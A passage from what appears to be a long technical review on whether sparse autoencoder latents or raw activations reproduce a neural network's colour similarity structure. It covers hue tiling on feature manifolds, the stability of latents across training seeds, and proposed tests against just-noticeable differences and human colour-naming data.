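| 6 | red, yellow, green, blue, black, white |
| 7 | red, yellow, green, blue, white, brown, dark blue-purple |
| 8 | red, yellow, green, blue, violet, white, black, brown |

With six vectors, the method found the four unique hues plus black and white. This set gave sparser codes and more accurate reconstructions than one aligned with the cone axes or one made of teal, lime, orange and purple. Rotating its hues in either direction increased the loss. Belsten and colleagues found the same general arrangement when they trained on each of their five image collections separately.

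The data therefore determine the six directions quite well, but the loss does not determine how many directions there should be. Belsten and colleagues single out the six-vector set because it matches the unique hues and is the only set that divides into three pairs of opposites. An analyst who didn't know which hues people see as pure might have chosen five or eight vectors, and would then have reported different basic colours.

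### Neighbours combine and opposites exclude

In the six-vector model, red and yellow are active together for an orange, but red and green are never active together. The search produces this pattern through the Gram matrix, *G*ᵢⱼ = **a**ᵢᵀ**a**ⱼ. A variable *u*ᵢ for each vector settles at

$$u_i=\mathbf{a}_i^{\mathsf T}\mathbf{x}-\sum_{j\neq i}G_{ij}\,s_j,\qquad s_i=\max(0,\,u_i-\lambda).$$

If two vectors point in similar directions, as green and yellow do, their inner product *G*ᵢⱼ is positive, and activity in one reduces activity in the other because the first already accounts for part of the colour. If the inner product is negative, as for red and blue, activity in one increases activity in the other, which lets the two together represent the purples between them.

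By that rule, red and green should strongly increase each other's activity, because their inner product is strongly negative. The sparsity penalty prevents this because red and green largely cancel out, so using both would raise the total strength without describing the colour any better. The same applies to blue and yellow and to black and white. With five vectors, only black and white exclude each other, and with four no pair does.

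The exclusion depends on the search. When Belsten and colleagues replaced the search with a single linear projection followed by a ReLU, red and green were both active for some colours, and so were blue and yellow. An SAE's encoder is also a linear map followed by a simple nonlinearity, so an SAE trained on the same colours might not keep opposites apart as well as the search does. The SAE can learn encoder directions that differ from its decoder directions, which may help.

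Opposite colors are not necessarily farther apart than other colors, even if their vectors never activate together. Pure red, yellow, green and blue each activate one vector, so at equal strength red is as far from yellow as from green. Belsten and colleagues combine each pair of mutually exclusive vectors into one axis with positive and negative values, which puts red farther from green than from yellow. Only the six-vector model yields three such axes.

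This study models the colours of separate pixels, without edges, objects or the layers of any trained network, so we cannot infer from it how many latents an SAE would use for a network's hues. But it shows that a sparse code can represent colour continuously by blending neighbouring hues. If the penalty were so strong that only one vector could be active at a time, the code would instead sort colours into categories.

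### Narrower latents on a circle

As a dictionary grows, it can keep dividing a continuous feature into smaller pieces. In *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025) trained ReLU SAEs on points spread around a circle, a simple example of a feature manifold (a feature that varies continuously along a curve or surface). SAEs with 4, 8 and 24 latents covered the circle with shorter and shorter arcs, one per latent. The loss kept falling until there were dozens of latents.

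This tiling lowers the sparsity penalty. Suppose the latents have evenly spaced directions of length 1, and the SAE reconstructs each point exactly from the two nearest latents. The total strength is 1 for a point on a latent's direction and 1/cos(*s*/2) for a point midway between two latents, where *s* is the angle between them. The midpoint value is 1.41 with 4 latents, 1.08 with 8 and 1.01 with 24, so adding latents keeps reducing the penalty, but by smaller amounts.

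Latents that tile a common feature are not available for rarer ones. To estimate the cost, Michaud and colleagues assumed that the *i*-th most common feature occurs with a frequency proportional to *i*^−(1+α), and that *n* latents reduce the loss on any feature to *n*^−β. If β is smaller than α, the number of features that a dictionary of *N* latents finds is

$$D(N)\propto N^{(1+\beta)/(1+\alpha)} .$$

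With α = 0.5 and β = 0.05, both within the range of the rough estimates, a dictionary with ten times as many latents would capture only five times as many features. In a simulation where the most common feature was a manifold and all the others were either present or absent, a dictionary with 100 million latents captured only 3 million features. A quality space built from such a dictionary would describe one quality in great detail and leave out many others.

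But the tiling stopped early when the points also varied in their distance from the centre, between 0.5 and 2 units. The loss then levelled off at about two latents per dimension, one for each direction along an axis. Colour may well behave this way. If distance from the centre represents saturation, a network's colours fill a disc, with vivid colours at the rim and greyish ones near the middle. Two latents for each of colour's three dimensions would make six, as in the set with the unique hues, although the search used for natural colours still found new directions with seven and eight.

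A likely reason for the early stop is that a ReLU latent needs a threshold to be active on only a short arc. Suppose the threshold makes a latent active within 45 degrees of its centre for points at a distance of 1 from the origin. The latent is then active within 69 degrees at a distance of 2, and never active at 0.5. A TopK SAE ranks its latents instead, and without offsets the ranking doesn't change with an input's length, so the early stop might not occur in TopK SAEs. Michaud and colleagues tested ReLU and JumpReLU, a variant that sets values below a threshold to zero.

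Michaud and colleagues leave open which case describes real networks. If latents were crowded along manifolds, many decoder directions would have very close neighbours. Few did in dictionaries for Gemma-2-2B, and in the closest pairs they examined from one dictionary, one latent in each pair was dead. A larger share had close neighbours in a dictionary for InceptionV1, but these could be duplicates.

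### Tiling in language models

Bhalla and colleagues found more direct evidence by giving Llama-3.1-8B about 900 prompts containing computer colour codes. The model's activations formed a curved surface, with hue running around it and lightness as a further dimension. Moving the activations along this surface smoothly changed the probabilities of colour names, so the model uses this arrangement. However, the model still learned these colours from text.

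They then trained SAEs of five designs, including TopK, on the same layer. The reconstruction of a manifold kept improving well beyond the number of latents that its dimensions required. A compact representation would have spanned the manifold with a few latents, all active at every point. Individual latents responded to limited ranges of a quality, and their responses rose and fell smoothly and overlapped. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) found similar families of latents in Claude 3.5 Haiku, where they divide up a curved representation of the number of characters in a line of text. The paper compares these latents to place cells, brain cells that are each active in one part of an animal's surroundings.

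Tiling also depends on how many latents the analyst allows to be active. In artificial data with four shapes present at once, such as circles and spheres, Bhalla and colleagues got the most compact representations with about four active latents. With more than that, many redundant latents covered each region.

### How far similarity reaches

Tiling limits how far apart two hues can be and still have any similarity. Suppose *N* latents have evenly spaced centres around the hue circle, and each is active only within one spacing of its centre. Two hues that are two spacings apart then have no active latent in common, because no centre is less than one spacing from both. The cosine between their codes is therefore zero once the hues differ by

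$$2\times\frac{360^\circ}{N}=\frac{720^\circ}{N}.$$

| Latents | Spacing | Similarity reaches zero by | In steps of a 60-JND circle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 90° | 180° | 30 |
| 8 | 45° | 90° | 15 |
| 24 | 15° | 30° | 5 |

On the usual computer colour wheel, orange is 30 degrees from red. With 24 latents, the two hues share no active latent, so red is as dissimilar to orange as to the hue directly opposite. With 8 latents, red and orange can share one. If each latent's strength falls evenly from 1 at its centre to 0 one spacing away, and red lies on a centre, their cosine is 0.45, so red is still more similar to orange than to the opposite hue.

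Similarity can also depend on where the centres lie. Two hues one spacing apart have a cosine of 0 if both lie on centres, because each activates a single, different latent. If both lie midway between centres, each activates two latents, one of which they share, and their cosine is 0.5. The difference in hue is the same in both cases, and the change in cosine need not correspond to anything in the network.

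Measuring distance by adding up short steps avoids both problems. With the same evenly falling strengths, a small change of hue δ moves the code a distance of √2 δ/*s* anywhere on the circle, where *s* is the spacing between neighbouring hue latents. Distances along the circle are then exactly proportional to differences in hue, as in Rosenthal's construction. But the circumference depends on the number of hue latents, *N*. It is √2*N*, or about 11 with 8 latents and 34 with 24. If both dictionaries used the same two latents for brightness, a step in hue would be three times as large relative to a step in brightness with 24 hue latents as with 8.

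How far similarity extends depends on how widely each latent responds, and in the circle experiment the latents narrowed as their number grew. The redundant latents in Llama could stay wide and so preserve similarity over longer distances. They can also wrongly make distant points more similar than nearby ones. On the curve for years, some latents responded to the last digit and were active once every ten years, so such a latent makes 1987 more similar to 1977 than to 1984.

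### Features with more than one dimension

If tiling breaks up a quality that the network represents as a whole, the whole curve or surface may be a better unit than the latent. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, which grouped latents for days and months, defines a multidimensional feature as irreducible if no rotation or shift splits it into either parts that vary independently or parts that are never active together. The two coordinates of a point on a circle do not vary independently, because knowing one leaves at most two possible values for the other. Whether hue and brightness count as separate features would depend on whether they vary independently in the inputs, so this test reflects the data as well as the network.

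The same paper tests whether models use their circles. Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B answered questions such as which day is two days from Monday. They got 31 and 29 of the 49 questions about days right, and did much better on months. In early layers, replacing the position on the circle with that of another day, and setting the rest of the activations to their average, shifted the answers almost as much as replacing the whole layer. When the experimenters tried positions all over the plane, Mistral's answer depended mainly on the angle. GPT-2 also has circles for days and months, but it got only 8 of the 49 questions about days right, so a circle alone does not show that a network can use it for a task.

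The circle in Mistral also includes values between the days. The activations for "very early on Monday" lay towards Sunday, and those for "very late on Monday" towards Tuesday. In GPT-2, the strongest direction of variation was the feature's intensity, which changed the circle's radius and made the shape more like a cone. Michaud and colleagues cite this as a reason to think variation in radius is realistic.

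A manifold still needs a measure of distance. Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025), in *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*, define a feature as a set of values with distances between them, such as hues with angles between them. They suppose that, for nearby values, the cosine between two representations is a function *g* of the squared distance *d*² between the values. For vectors **u** and **v** of length 1, the squared distance is 2 − 2cos(**u**, **v**), so when *d* is small

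$$\lVert\mathbf{u}-\mathbf{v}\rVert\approx\sqrt{-2g'(0)}\;d .$$

Adding up such steps gives a length along the manifold that is proportional to the length of the path through the feature's values. The cosine only has to be right for close neighbours, because longer distances are sums of small steps, as they are in a quality space built from JNDs.

Modell and colleagues tested the idea on text embeddings from OpenAI. The embeddings for colour names formed a loop in the order of the colour wheel, but the evidence that distances along it matched differences in hue was weak. The match was stronger for dates, with a correlation of 0.97. In GPT-2, years lay along a curve in almost perfect order, but recent years were further apart, so their spacing fitted a logarithmic time scale much better than a linear one, with a correlation of 0.99. A manifold can therefore have the right order but the wrong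 distances, so a loop of hues does not by itself show that the distances along it match differences in hue. Modell and colleagues also had to reduce the text embeddings to a few dimensions to find these matches, and they think the dimensions they left out contain real structure.

### The manifold or the latent as the unit

Modell (2026), in *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition*, estimates a whole manifold without training a dictionary. Let *z* be the value of one quality and φ(*z*) its point on the manifold. Modell treats an activation vector as φ(*z*) plus a contribution from everything else in the input. He first looks for functions of *z* that a linear map can predict from the activations, then finds the directions that encode them. In Llama 2-7b, he used the release dates of 29,503 songs, films and books to estimate a manifold for time. Moving the activations along this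 manifold influenced the release year the model gave for a work.

For hue, the corresponding distance would be ‖φ(*z*) − φ(*z*′)‖, or the length of the curve between the two points. Either measure can vary gradually all the way around the circle, and neither depends on the number of latents. However, the analyst has to supply the hue of every input, so the method cannot discover a quality that nobody has labeled. It also assumes that the quality varies independently of everything else, which is false for hue if most of the round things in the images are red.

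The manifold fits a quality dimension better than a single latent. A latent covers only one arc of hues, and an analyst needs the other latents and their arrangement to relate that arc to the rest. To keep using a dictionary, the analyst can treat groups or blocks of latents as the units.

The smoothness that HOT-4 requires includes continuity. An SAE with a ReLU is continuous, since a small change in its input makes only a small change in its code. A TopK SAE is discontinuous because when one latent overtakes another for the last active place, the overtaken latent's activation drops to zero in a single step. JumpReLU has a similar jump at its threshold.

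The smoothness of the code also depends on how much its latents overlap. In the calculation for the hue circle, a change of one JND, or 6 degrees, moves the code by 0.19 with 8 latents, 0.57 with 24, and 1.41 with 60. The last figure is the full distance between hues that share no active latents, as in the code with one neuron per shade. A sparse code for hue can thus be smooth when its latents are broad, but it loses the graded similarity that HOT-4 requires as they narrow towards a single JND.

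If the manifold is the unit, "sparse" applies to the number of manifolds active for any one input, which may be small. A coloured patch will still usually have non-zero values on all the coordinates of its colour manifold. Sparseness in HOT-4 concerns neurons, so a low-dimensional manifold spread across thousands of neurons could be smooth without being sparse in that sense.

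## Whether retraining gives the same features

The random seed that sets an SAE's initial weights is unrelated to the network under study. If a quality space built from SAE features belongs to the network, it should stay the same when an analyst changes only the seed.

To check whether retraining gives the same features, the analyst trains two SAEs on the same activations and looks for latents that appear in both. The order of latents in a dictionary is arbitrary, and reordering them doesn't change the distances between codes, so the analyst pairs each latent in one dictionary with exactly one in the other. The analyst uses the pairing that maximizes the average cosine between the paired latents' directions, then counts the pairs whose cosine exceeds a threshold.

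### Counting the latents that return

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs with 32,768 latents on the sixth MLP of Pythia-160M, a small language model. They paired latents between SAEs twice, once by encoder directions and once by decoder directions. They counted a latent as shared if it got the same partner both times, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each pairing. Only 42 per cent of latents were shared. For SAEs with about 131,000 latents on an MLP of Llama 3 8B, 30 per cent were. When Paulo and Belrose trained nine SAEs on Pythia, about 35 per cent of each SAE's latents had no partner in any of the other eight.

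Some of the latents without partners were meaningful. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description predicted its activity well. The latent paired with it in the other dictionary responded to short strings of characters inside longer words.

In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) used a looser rule. They counted a latent as reappearing if any latent in the other run had a similar decoder direction. They trained 96 TopK SAEs on one layer of GPT-2, each with 16,384 latents, and found that an average latent reappeared in about 75 per cent of the other runs.

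| Design | Active latents | Variance explained | Latents that return in at least 95% of runs | Latents that return in at most 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 62 | 83% | 81% | 0.3% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88% | 62% | 3% |
| TopK | 32 | 86% | 62% | 5% |
| TopK | 64 | 89% | 52% | 10% |

ReLU SAEs were the most stable but reconstructed the activations least accurately. Paulo and Belrose also found ReLU SAEs more stable than TopK SAEs. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, found TopK more stable than ReLU on Pythia-160M. Their matched TopK latents had an average cosine of about 0.80, among the highest of the seven designs they tried. They had tuned each design for consistency, and their ReLU SAEs had many rarely active latents that lowered the average. The ranking therefore seems to depend on the settings as well as the design.

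Training settings can greatly affect how many features return. Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained three TopK SAEs at each of three sparsity levels on an even smaller Pythia model. With 64 active latents, 64 per cent of the dictionary returned in all three runs. With 128 it was 56 per cent, and with 256 only 3 per cent, partly because most latents in those dictionaries were almost never active. Larger dictionaries also agree less. Peng and colleagues found that the share of matched latents fell from 92 per cent with 512 latents to 55 per cent with 32,768. Longer training improves agreement, but Gerasimov and colleagues still found about 8 per cent of latents unstable after ten billion tokens.

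These figures may overstate how consistently retraining gives the same features. Paulo and Belrose, Gerasimov and colleagues, and Lim and colleagues all gave every run the same data in the same order. Lim and colleagues point out that this probably makes the dictionaries easier to match.

Latents from different training runs can have similar directions but different effects on the network's output. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, removed a latent's contribution from a layer of an image model, measured the change in the model's output, and repeated this with the latent's partner from another run. Li counted the two as equivalent if their effects differed by no more than half the size of the first latent's effect. Between 12 and 70 per cent of pairs met this criterion, depending on the model, layer and dictionary size. In a middle layer of DINOv2,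 208 of the 512 pairs with encoder and decoder cosines above 0.7 failed to meet it.

### Why equally good dictionaries differ

The training loss rewards accurate reconstruction from few latents, and many dictionaries can do this about equally well. Paulo and Belrose attribute the differences between runs to the shape of the loss, which has many local minima. The seed influences which minimum training reaches.

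Two SAEs can have closely matching latents and still give different similarities for the same pair of hues. Suppose one SAE covers a network's hue circle with eight latents, as in the earlier example, and a second SAE has the same arrangement turned by 22.5 degrees. If all hues are equally common, the two SAEs reconstruct them equally well. Each latent has a partner in the other SAE with a cosine of 0.92, so an analyst would count all eight as shared. But two hues at the centres of neighbouring latents in the first SAE have codes with a cosine of 0 in that SAE and 0.5 in the second.

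Matching latents therefore do not guarantee matching similarities. Measuring distance by adding up short steps around the circle works better here, because rotating the latents does not change the circle's length. The lengths would still differ if one run had eight latents for hue and the other had twelve.

Song and colleagues adapted a theorem that gives strict conditions under which two dictionaries must be identical, apart from the order and scale of their latents. Both must perfectly reconstruct a suitable set of inputs with at most *k* active latents, and neither can produce the same activations from two different codes with that few active latents. For 16,384 latents with 64 active, the theorem's set has about 10³⁶³ inputs. Smaller sets can be enough. In a toy problem with 16 features, TopK SAEs came close to recovering the true dictionary from 50,000 inputs, compared with 940,800 in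 the theorem's set.

The toy SAEs had exactly as many latents as features. When Song and colleagues gave SAEs 160 latents for 80 features, the best-matching latents still had an average cosine of 0.95 with the true features. But agreement between two runs was only 0.77, because several latents could represent the same feature well and different runs learned different ones. With 80 latents for 800 features, agreement between runs fell to 0.60, because no dictionary could include every feature.

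An SAE can also reconstruct activations well long before its latents stabilise. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared SAEs trained on small amounts of data with a reference trained on 500 million tokens. For one SAE design on Gemma-2-2B, five million tokens were enough to preserve most of the language model's predictions, but only 2 per cent of latents closely matched those in the reference. With 50 million tokens, 29 per cent did.

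### Assumptions shared by every run

Runs with different seeds could agree perfectly and still be wrong, because every run of one design has the same limitations. Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Projecting Assumptions*, argue that each design can isolate only concepts with a certain geometry. A ReLU or JumpReLU latent is active on one side of a flat boundary, so it can isolate a concept only if such a boundary separates that concept from the others. TopK latents compete with one another, which suits concepts separated by angle, but fixing the number of active latents amounts to assuming that every concept has the same number of dimensions.

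Colour could violate both assumptions. Suppose a network's colours fill a disc, with greys in the middle and vivid colours at the rim. A ReLU latent is active on one side of a flat boundary, so if it is active at the centre, it is also active on at least half of the rim. No single ReLU latent could therefore be active for greys and inactive for all vivid colours. A TopK SAE without offsets would activate the same latents for a greyish red and a vivid red, because they lie at the same angle.

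In experiments with artificial data and real activations, Hindupur and colleagues found that SAEs missed concepts that didn't fit the SAEs' assumptions. A new type of SAE, designed for concepts with curved boundaries and different numbers of dimensions, found some concepts that the other SAEs had missed. A quality space could therefore be the same for every seed but still change with the type of SAE.

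### Attempts to make dictionaries repeatable

One remedy is to keep the decoder directions close to actual data. *Archetypal SAE* (Fel, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) requires each direction to be a weighted average of typical activations, allowing a small correction. On DINOv2, this raised the average cosine between matched latents from 0.54 for an ordinary TopK SAE to 0.93, while the variance explained stayed at about 89 per cent.

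*Ablating Archetypes* (2026) argues that this gain is an artefact of how the SAEs begin training and how the score measures stability, so it may be weak evidence about the network. Fel and colleagues' published code always starts the weights for the averages at the same values. Runs that use the same set of typical activations therefore start with the same dictionary, which makes it less surprising that they finish with similar ones.

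In *Beyond SAEs*, Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026) replaced the encoder with a search for the best code for each input. They also recalculated the strengths of the active latents without the sparsity penalty, and discouraged near-duplicate latents from being active together. Across four image and language models, the average cosine between matched directions was 0.84, and the average correlation between matched latents' activations was 0.78. These scores were 17.6 and 35.9 per cent higher than the averages for six SAE designs, but only 1.9 and 13.3 per cent higher than the best design on each measure. The improvement in activation correlation matters more for distances between codes than the improvement in cosine.

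The tests also showed that near-duplicate latents can make the agreement score misleadingly high. On the image model CLIP, leaving out the penalty for near-duplicates raised the agreement between directions from 0.78 to 0.85, but 5,564 of the 12,288 latents were then near-duplicates. Such a dictionary could count one difference between two inputs several times.

A small change to the loss can sometimes make the same features recur after retraining. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that when one type of SAE for GPT-2 was retrained, only 11 per cent of the 50 most important latents recurred. Adding a penalty on the latents' strengths raised this to 98 per cent and slightly improved reconstruction. Gerasimov and colleagues instead pooled latents from many runs, removed duplicates, and initialised new SAEs with those most likely to recur. After brief training,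 these SAEs were more stable than ordinary ones and reconstructed almost as well.

### SAEs trained on random networks

A clear description of a latent is weak evidence that the latent reflects something the network has learned. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on language models with random weights. In many settings, these SAEs scored about as well on interpretability and reconstruction as SAEs for trained models. A model with random weights has learned nothing, but its activations still depend on its input text, so an SAE can presumably pick up regularities in that text.

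Repeatability distinguishes trained networks from random ones better than descriptions of their latents do. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on GPT-2 with random weights, few latents recurred across seeds, even though many still had accurate descriptions. The latents that recur in the trained model are therefore unlikely to come only from the text and the SAE's design. If a latent for scarlet recurs in other runs, that is better evidence that it reflects something in the network than a convincing label would be.

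### Raw activations and retraining

Raw activations don't have this problem. Once an analyst has chosen a layer, a network without internal noise always gives the same activations for the same input, and the distances between those activations don't depend on a second training run.

Retraining the network itself does change its activations. *Language, Not Code Abstraction* (2026), for example, trains five copies of GPT-2 small on each of five collections of text and uses CKA to measure how similarly the copies arrange the same sentences. However, Rosenthal's allowance for differences between perceivers covers two copies of a network but not two SAEs trained on one copy.

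### What instability does to the proposal

A quality space consists of similarities between inputs, and these can sometimes stay the same when the latents change, as the length of the hue circle did when all the latents turned. Instability therefore doesn't necessarily refute the sparse-feature proposal. It would if each latent stood for a quality, because retraining an SAE would then give the same network a different set of qualities, with no basis in the network for choosing between the sets.

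An analyst could instead keep only the latents that recur in nearly every run. Gerasimov and colleagues found that these latents account for most of the reconstruction and matter most for the model's predictions, but *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* reports that in some models the 50 most important latents recurred less often than the average latent. Rarely active latents also recur less. In Song and colleagues' Pythia dictionaries, the average cosine between matched latents was 0.96 for the most active group and 0.51 for the least active. A latent for one narrow range of reds would probably be rarely active, so dropping unstable latents could merge shades that the network distinguishes.

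The threshold for a match is also loose. A cosine of 0.7 allows an angle of almost 46 degrees, so in a dictionary with eight hue latents, a latent could match its neighbour's counterpart. Lim and colleagues checked for such mistakes by comparing activations. The median correlation between matched latents was 0.90, while the second-best matches had almost no correlation, so most of their matches seem correct.

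Different runs may divide up the same structure in different ways, which is the most hopeful possibility for sparse features. Gerasimov and colleagues found that latents that don't match across seeds still occupy similar subspaces. They reproduced the effect with artificial data in which 20 of 100 features lay in one plane. SAEs reliably recovered the other 80, but the latents for the plane changed from run to run.

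This support is only indirect, because two runs could share a large region and still arrange the reds within it differently. By their measure, the unstable latents in GPT-2 spread over roughly 450 to 500 of the layer's 768 dimensions. Li's results also count against feature splitting as the main reason some latents lack partners, because combining latents from the second dictionary reproduced few effects beyond those a single partner had reproduced.

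An analyst could test this possibility by training SAEs from several seeds and using RSA to compare their tables of code distances for the same closely spaced stimuli. If the tables agreed even though many latents had no counterparts in the other SAEs, the similarities would have been preserved despite the change of axes. If the tables agreed only after the analyst removed unstable latents, the proposal would apply only to the latents that recur. If they disagreed even then, distances between the codes could not be the network's quality space.

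The test should use plain distances between codes or sums of short steps between them, because decoder-weighted distances stay close to distances between raw activations and would probably agree whatever the seed.

No published study appears to have compared the distances between stimuli across training runs. Choi and colleagues came close when they grouped their latents for CLIP into clusters and found that the clusters had similar sizes and centres in different runs, but they compared directions in the dictionaries rather than these distances.

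Existing results suggest that large differences between inputs would survive retraining better than small ones. By the averages Gerasimov and colleagues report, about 38 of the 64 latents active on a typical token return in at least 95 per cent of runs, and only about 3 almost never return. Inputs that are clearly alike should therefore share many latents under any seed. But two neighbouring shades may differ in only a few narrow latents, and if those change with the seed, the distance between the shades could change too.

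## Testing both spaces against discrimination and similarity judgements

An analyst can use a candidate quality space to predict which stimuli a network will confuse and which it will easily tell apart. To test the raw activations and the SAE codes by the same standard, the analyst needs a record of the network's discriminations that comes from neither.

### Measuring what a network can tell apart

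Suppose the network is an image classifier and the quality is hue. The analyst generates a series of patches whose hues differ by equal steps, each much smaller than any difference the network is likely to detect. The analyst then repeats the series with larger patches and different backgrounds, because the distance between two hues should not depend on patch size or background.

The analyst next finds the network's just-noticeable differences (JNDs). The analyst adds random noise to the pixels, like the grain in a photograph, so that tiny differences in output don't all count. The network receives each patch many times with fresh noise, and the analyst trains a small classifier to identify, from the network's outputs alone, which of two patches the network received. Two patches are one JND apart if the classifier is right about, say, 75 per cent of new presentations, where guessing would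 give 50. The analyst then completes the table by counting the JNDs between more distant patches.

The noise level is arbitrary, but when the noise is weak, doubling it should roughly double every JND and leave the ratios between distances about the same. The analyst can check this by repeating the measurement at several noise levels.

The choice of outputs matters more. An object classifier may give a red car and a blue car nearly the same scores, even if one of its middle layers separates the two colours clearly. An analyst who relied on those scores would conclude that the network has a coarse colour space. The analyst could first train the network to report colours, much as experimenters train animals, but the training might change the similarities being measured. Reading the colours directly from the middle layer would show what information the layer contains, but not whether the network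 uses it.

### Comparing each space with the JNDs

For the same patches, the analyst records one layer's activations, encodes them with an SAE and builds four tables: cosines between raw activations, cosines between plain codes, decoder-weighted cosines, and distances within a group of colour latents. The analyst then uses RSA to correlate each table with the table of JNDs. A rank correlation is safer than one that assumes a linear relationship, because perceived similarity can fall off exponentially with distance in a psychological space, as Fleming and Shea point out.

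A single correlation over all pairs would hide the errors that matter most for Rosenthal's theory. A circle of 60 hues, each one JND from the next, has 1,770 pairs, but only 60 of them are neighbours. Most of the distances between neighbours could therefore be wrong and the correlation could still be high. The analyst should check separately that pairs one JND apart are all about equally far apart in the candidate space.

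Plain codes could easily fail this check. In the earlier example of a hue circle with eight latents, the cosine distance (1 minus the cosine) is about 0.012 for a JND that starts at the centre of a latent's range, but 0.035 for a JND midway between two centres. Both differences are equally hard for the network to detect, but the second is about three times as large in the codes.

Physical similarity can also make a space look better than it is. Similar colours usually produce similar activations and are usually hard to tell apart, so almost any reasonable table will correlate with the JNDs. Igali and Shamoi (2026), in *Beyond Color Geometry*, deal with this problem through partial correlation. If *s* is the candidate space, *j* the JNDs and *p* the physical differences between the colours, the correlation that remains after removing the effect of *p* is

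$$\rho_{sj\cdot p}=\frac{\rho_{sj}-\rho_{sp}\,\rho_{jp}}{\sqrt{(1-\rho_{sp}^2)(1-\rho_{jp}^2)}} .$$

For example, a space might correlate at 0.70 with the JNDs and at 0.60 with the physical differences, while the JNDs and the physical differences correlate at 0.90 with each other. The partial correlation between the space and the JNDs, controlling for the physical differences, is then 0.46.

The analyst repeats the comparison with dictionaries of several sizes and several seeds for each size. It's best to choose the layer, the SAE's settings and the groups of latents using one set of hues and test them on another. SAEs have far more settings than raw activations do, so they have more chances to match the JNDs by luck.

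The analyst also needs an SAE with random weights as a control. Inputs with similar activations tend to activate the same random latents, so even an untrained SAE's codes preserve some of the similarities between raw activations. A trained SAE's match to the JNDs is evidence for the learned features only if it is better than the untrained SAE's match.

| Result | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Raw cosines match the JNDs when only hue varies, but not when patch size varies too | Raw distance mixes colour with size |
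| Plain codes rank near pairs correctly but make all distant pairs equally dissimilar | The latents are narrow, though sums of short steps may still work |
| A JND is much longer in some parts of the code space than in others | Latents have split, absorbed one another or tiled the hues |
| Decoder-weighted codes do no better than raw cosines | The dictionary has mostly reproduced the raw geometry |
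| The match changes with dictionary size or seed | The similarities depend partly on the analyst's settings |
| An untrained SAE does as well as a trained one | The match doesn't depend on learned features |
| No table matches | The layer is wrong, or later layers use its activations in a way that none of the distances captures |

The best result for sparse features would be a group of colour latents that, for any seed, matched the JNDs better than raw cosines did when size and background varied. Nobody appears to have run this full test, but several studies have run parts of it.

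### Colour thresholds in vision encoders

In 1942, David MacAdam found that the colours people cannot tell apart from a given colour fill an ellipse on a standard colour diagram, and that the ellipse's size and direction vary across the diagram. In *Do Vision Encoders Exhibit Human-like Color Thresholds?* (2026), Ehab, Hernández-Cámara and colleagues tested whether 50 vision encoders, networks that turn images into vectors, have similar regions. They used 18 reference colours and four levels of saturation, and calculated the human ellipses with the current standard formula for colour difference.

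Around each reference colour, the researchers sampled 250 colours inside the ellipse and 250 outside it. They gave an encoder a flat patch of each colour and picked the 250 patches whose vectors had the smallest cosine distance from the reference. The score was the number of colours that were both picked and inside the ellipse, divided by the number that met at least one of those conditions. The best encoder, AIM-v2, scored about 0.22. Encoders trained without labels or captions generally did better than the others, and VGG-16, a classifier from 2014, was competitive with much newer and larger models.

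Ehab and colleagues interpret these scores as weak agreement with people, but the scores are too low for the procedure they describe. A random choice of 250 colours would include about 125 from inside the ellipse and score 125/375, or one third. A score of 0.22 means only about 90 of the chosen colours were inside. Ranking the colours by their straight-line distance from the reference would score about 0.86 if the ellipse were twice as long as it is wide. Either the best of 50 encoders systematically placed distinguishable colours closer to the reference than indistinguishable ones, which seems unlikely, or the published scores come from a different calculation. Until someone resolves this, the scores are poor evidence of how human-like the encoders are.

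The maps of cosine distance around each reference colour are more informative. In every encoder, distance grew faster in some directions than in others, and these directions changed with hue. In DINOv2 and some other encoders, they often lined up with the long and short axes of the human discrimination ellipses.

This method also can't measure a network's own threshold. Ehab and colleagues always picked 250 colours because the human ellipse contained that many. If an encoder could only separate colours that differed by ten times as much as people need, in every direction, its score would not change. The study compares the shape of a region of raw similarity with the shape of a region of human confusion, but it doesn't show which colours the encoder's outputs can separate.

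### Colour categories in vision encoders

Igali and Shamoi compared raw activations with the way people name colours, as modelled by COLIBRI. This model was fitted to a survey of 2,496 people and gives every colour a degree of membership in each of 86 overlapping categories, so a colour can be partly red and partly dark red. Igali and Shamoi gave eleven vision transformers 330 standard colour samples, each as a flat patch and as a shaded sphere. They then used RSA to compare the cosine distances between the samples in each transformer with the distances between the samples' COLIBRI memberships.

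The closest matches came from two masked autoencoders, which learn by reconstructing hidden parts of images and are unrelated to sparse autoencoders. For spheres, the better of the two had a correlation of 0.67, and the best other encoder had 0.58. After Igali and Shamoi removed the effect of ordinary colour distance, the corresponding correlations were 0.47 and 0.28. When they clustered each encoder's vectors and compared the clusters with the main colour names, all the encoders did about equally well. A test that used only broad categories would therefore have missed the differences in graded similarity.

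In some encoders, the similarities between colours in raw activations depended on the object shown. One CLIP model's similarities had a correlation with COLIBRI of 0.40 for flat patches and 0.56 for spheres, while the choice of object made almost no difference for the masked autoencoders. An analyst who wants a colour space from CLIP's raw activations would have to specify patches or spheres, which suggests that colour may not be separate from shape in those activations. In most encoders, the match was best in early layers and declined towards the output, but it didn't decline in the masked autoencoders.

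The ranking of encoders also seems to depend on which human data they are compared with. AIM-v2 scored highest on thresholds and the masked autoencoders on colour names. Ehab and colleagues cite a study by Nipun Wickramanayaka and Masafumi Oizumi that compared 16 networks with people's similarity judgements for 93 colours and found detailed agreement only in CLIP models. The studies used different stimuli and methods, so the human data may not be the only reason their results differ. But an analyst who used human data to choose between two spaces would first have to decide whether to use names, similarity judgements or thresholds.

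### Dimensions fitted to choices

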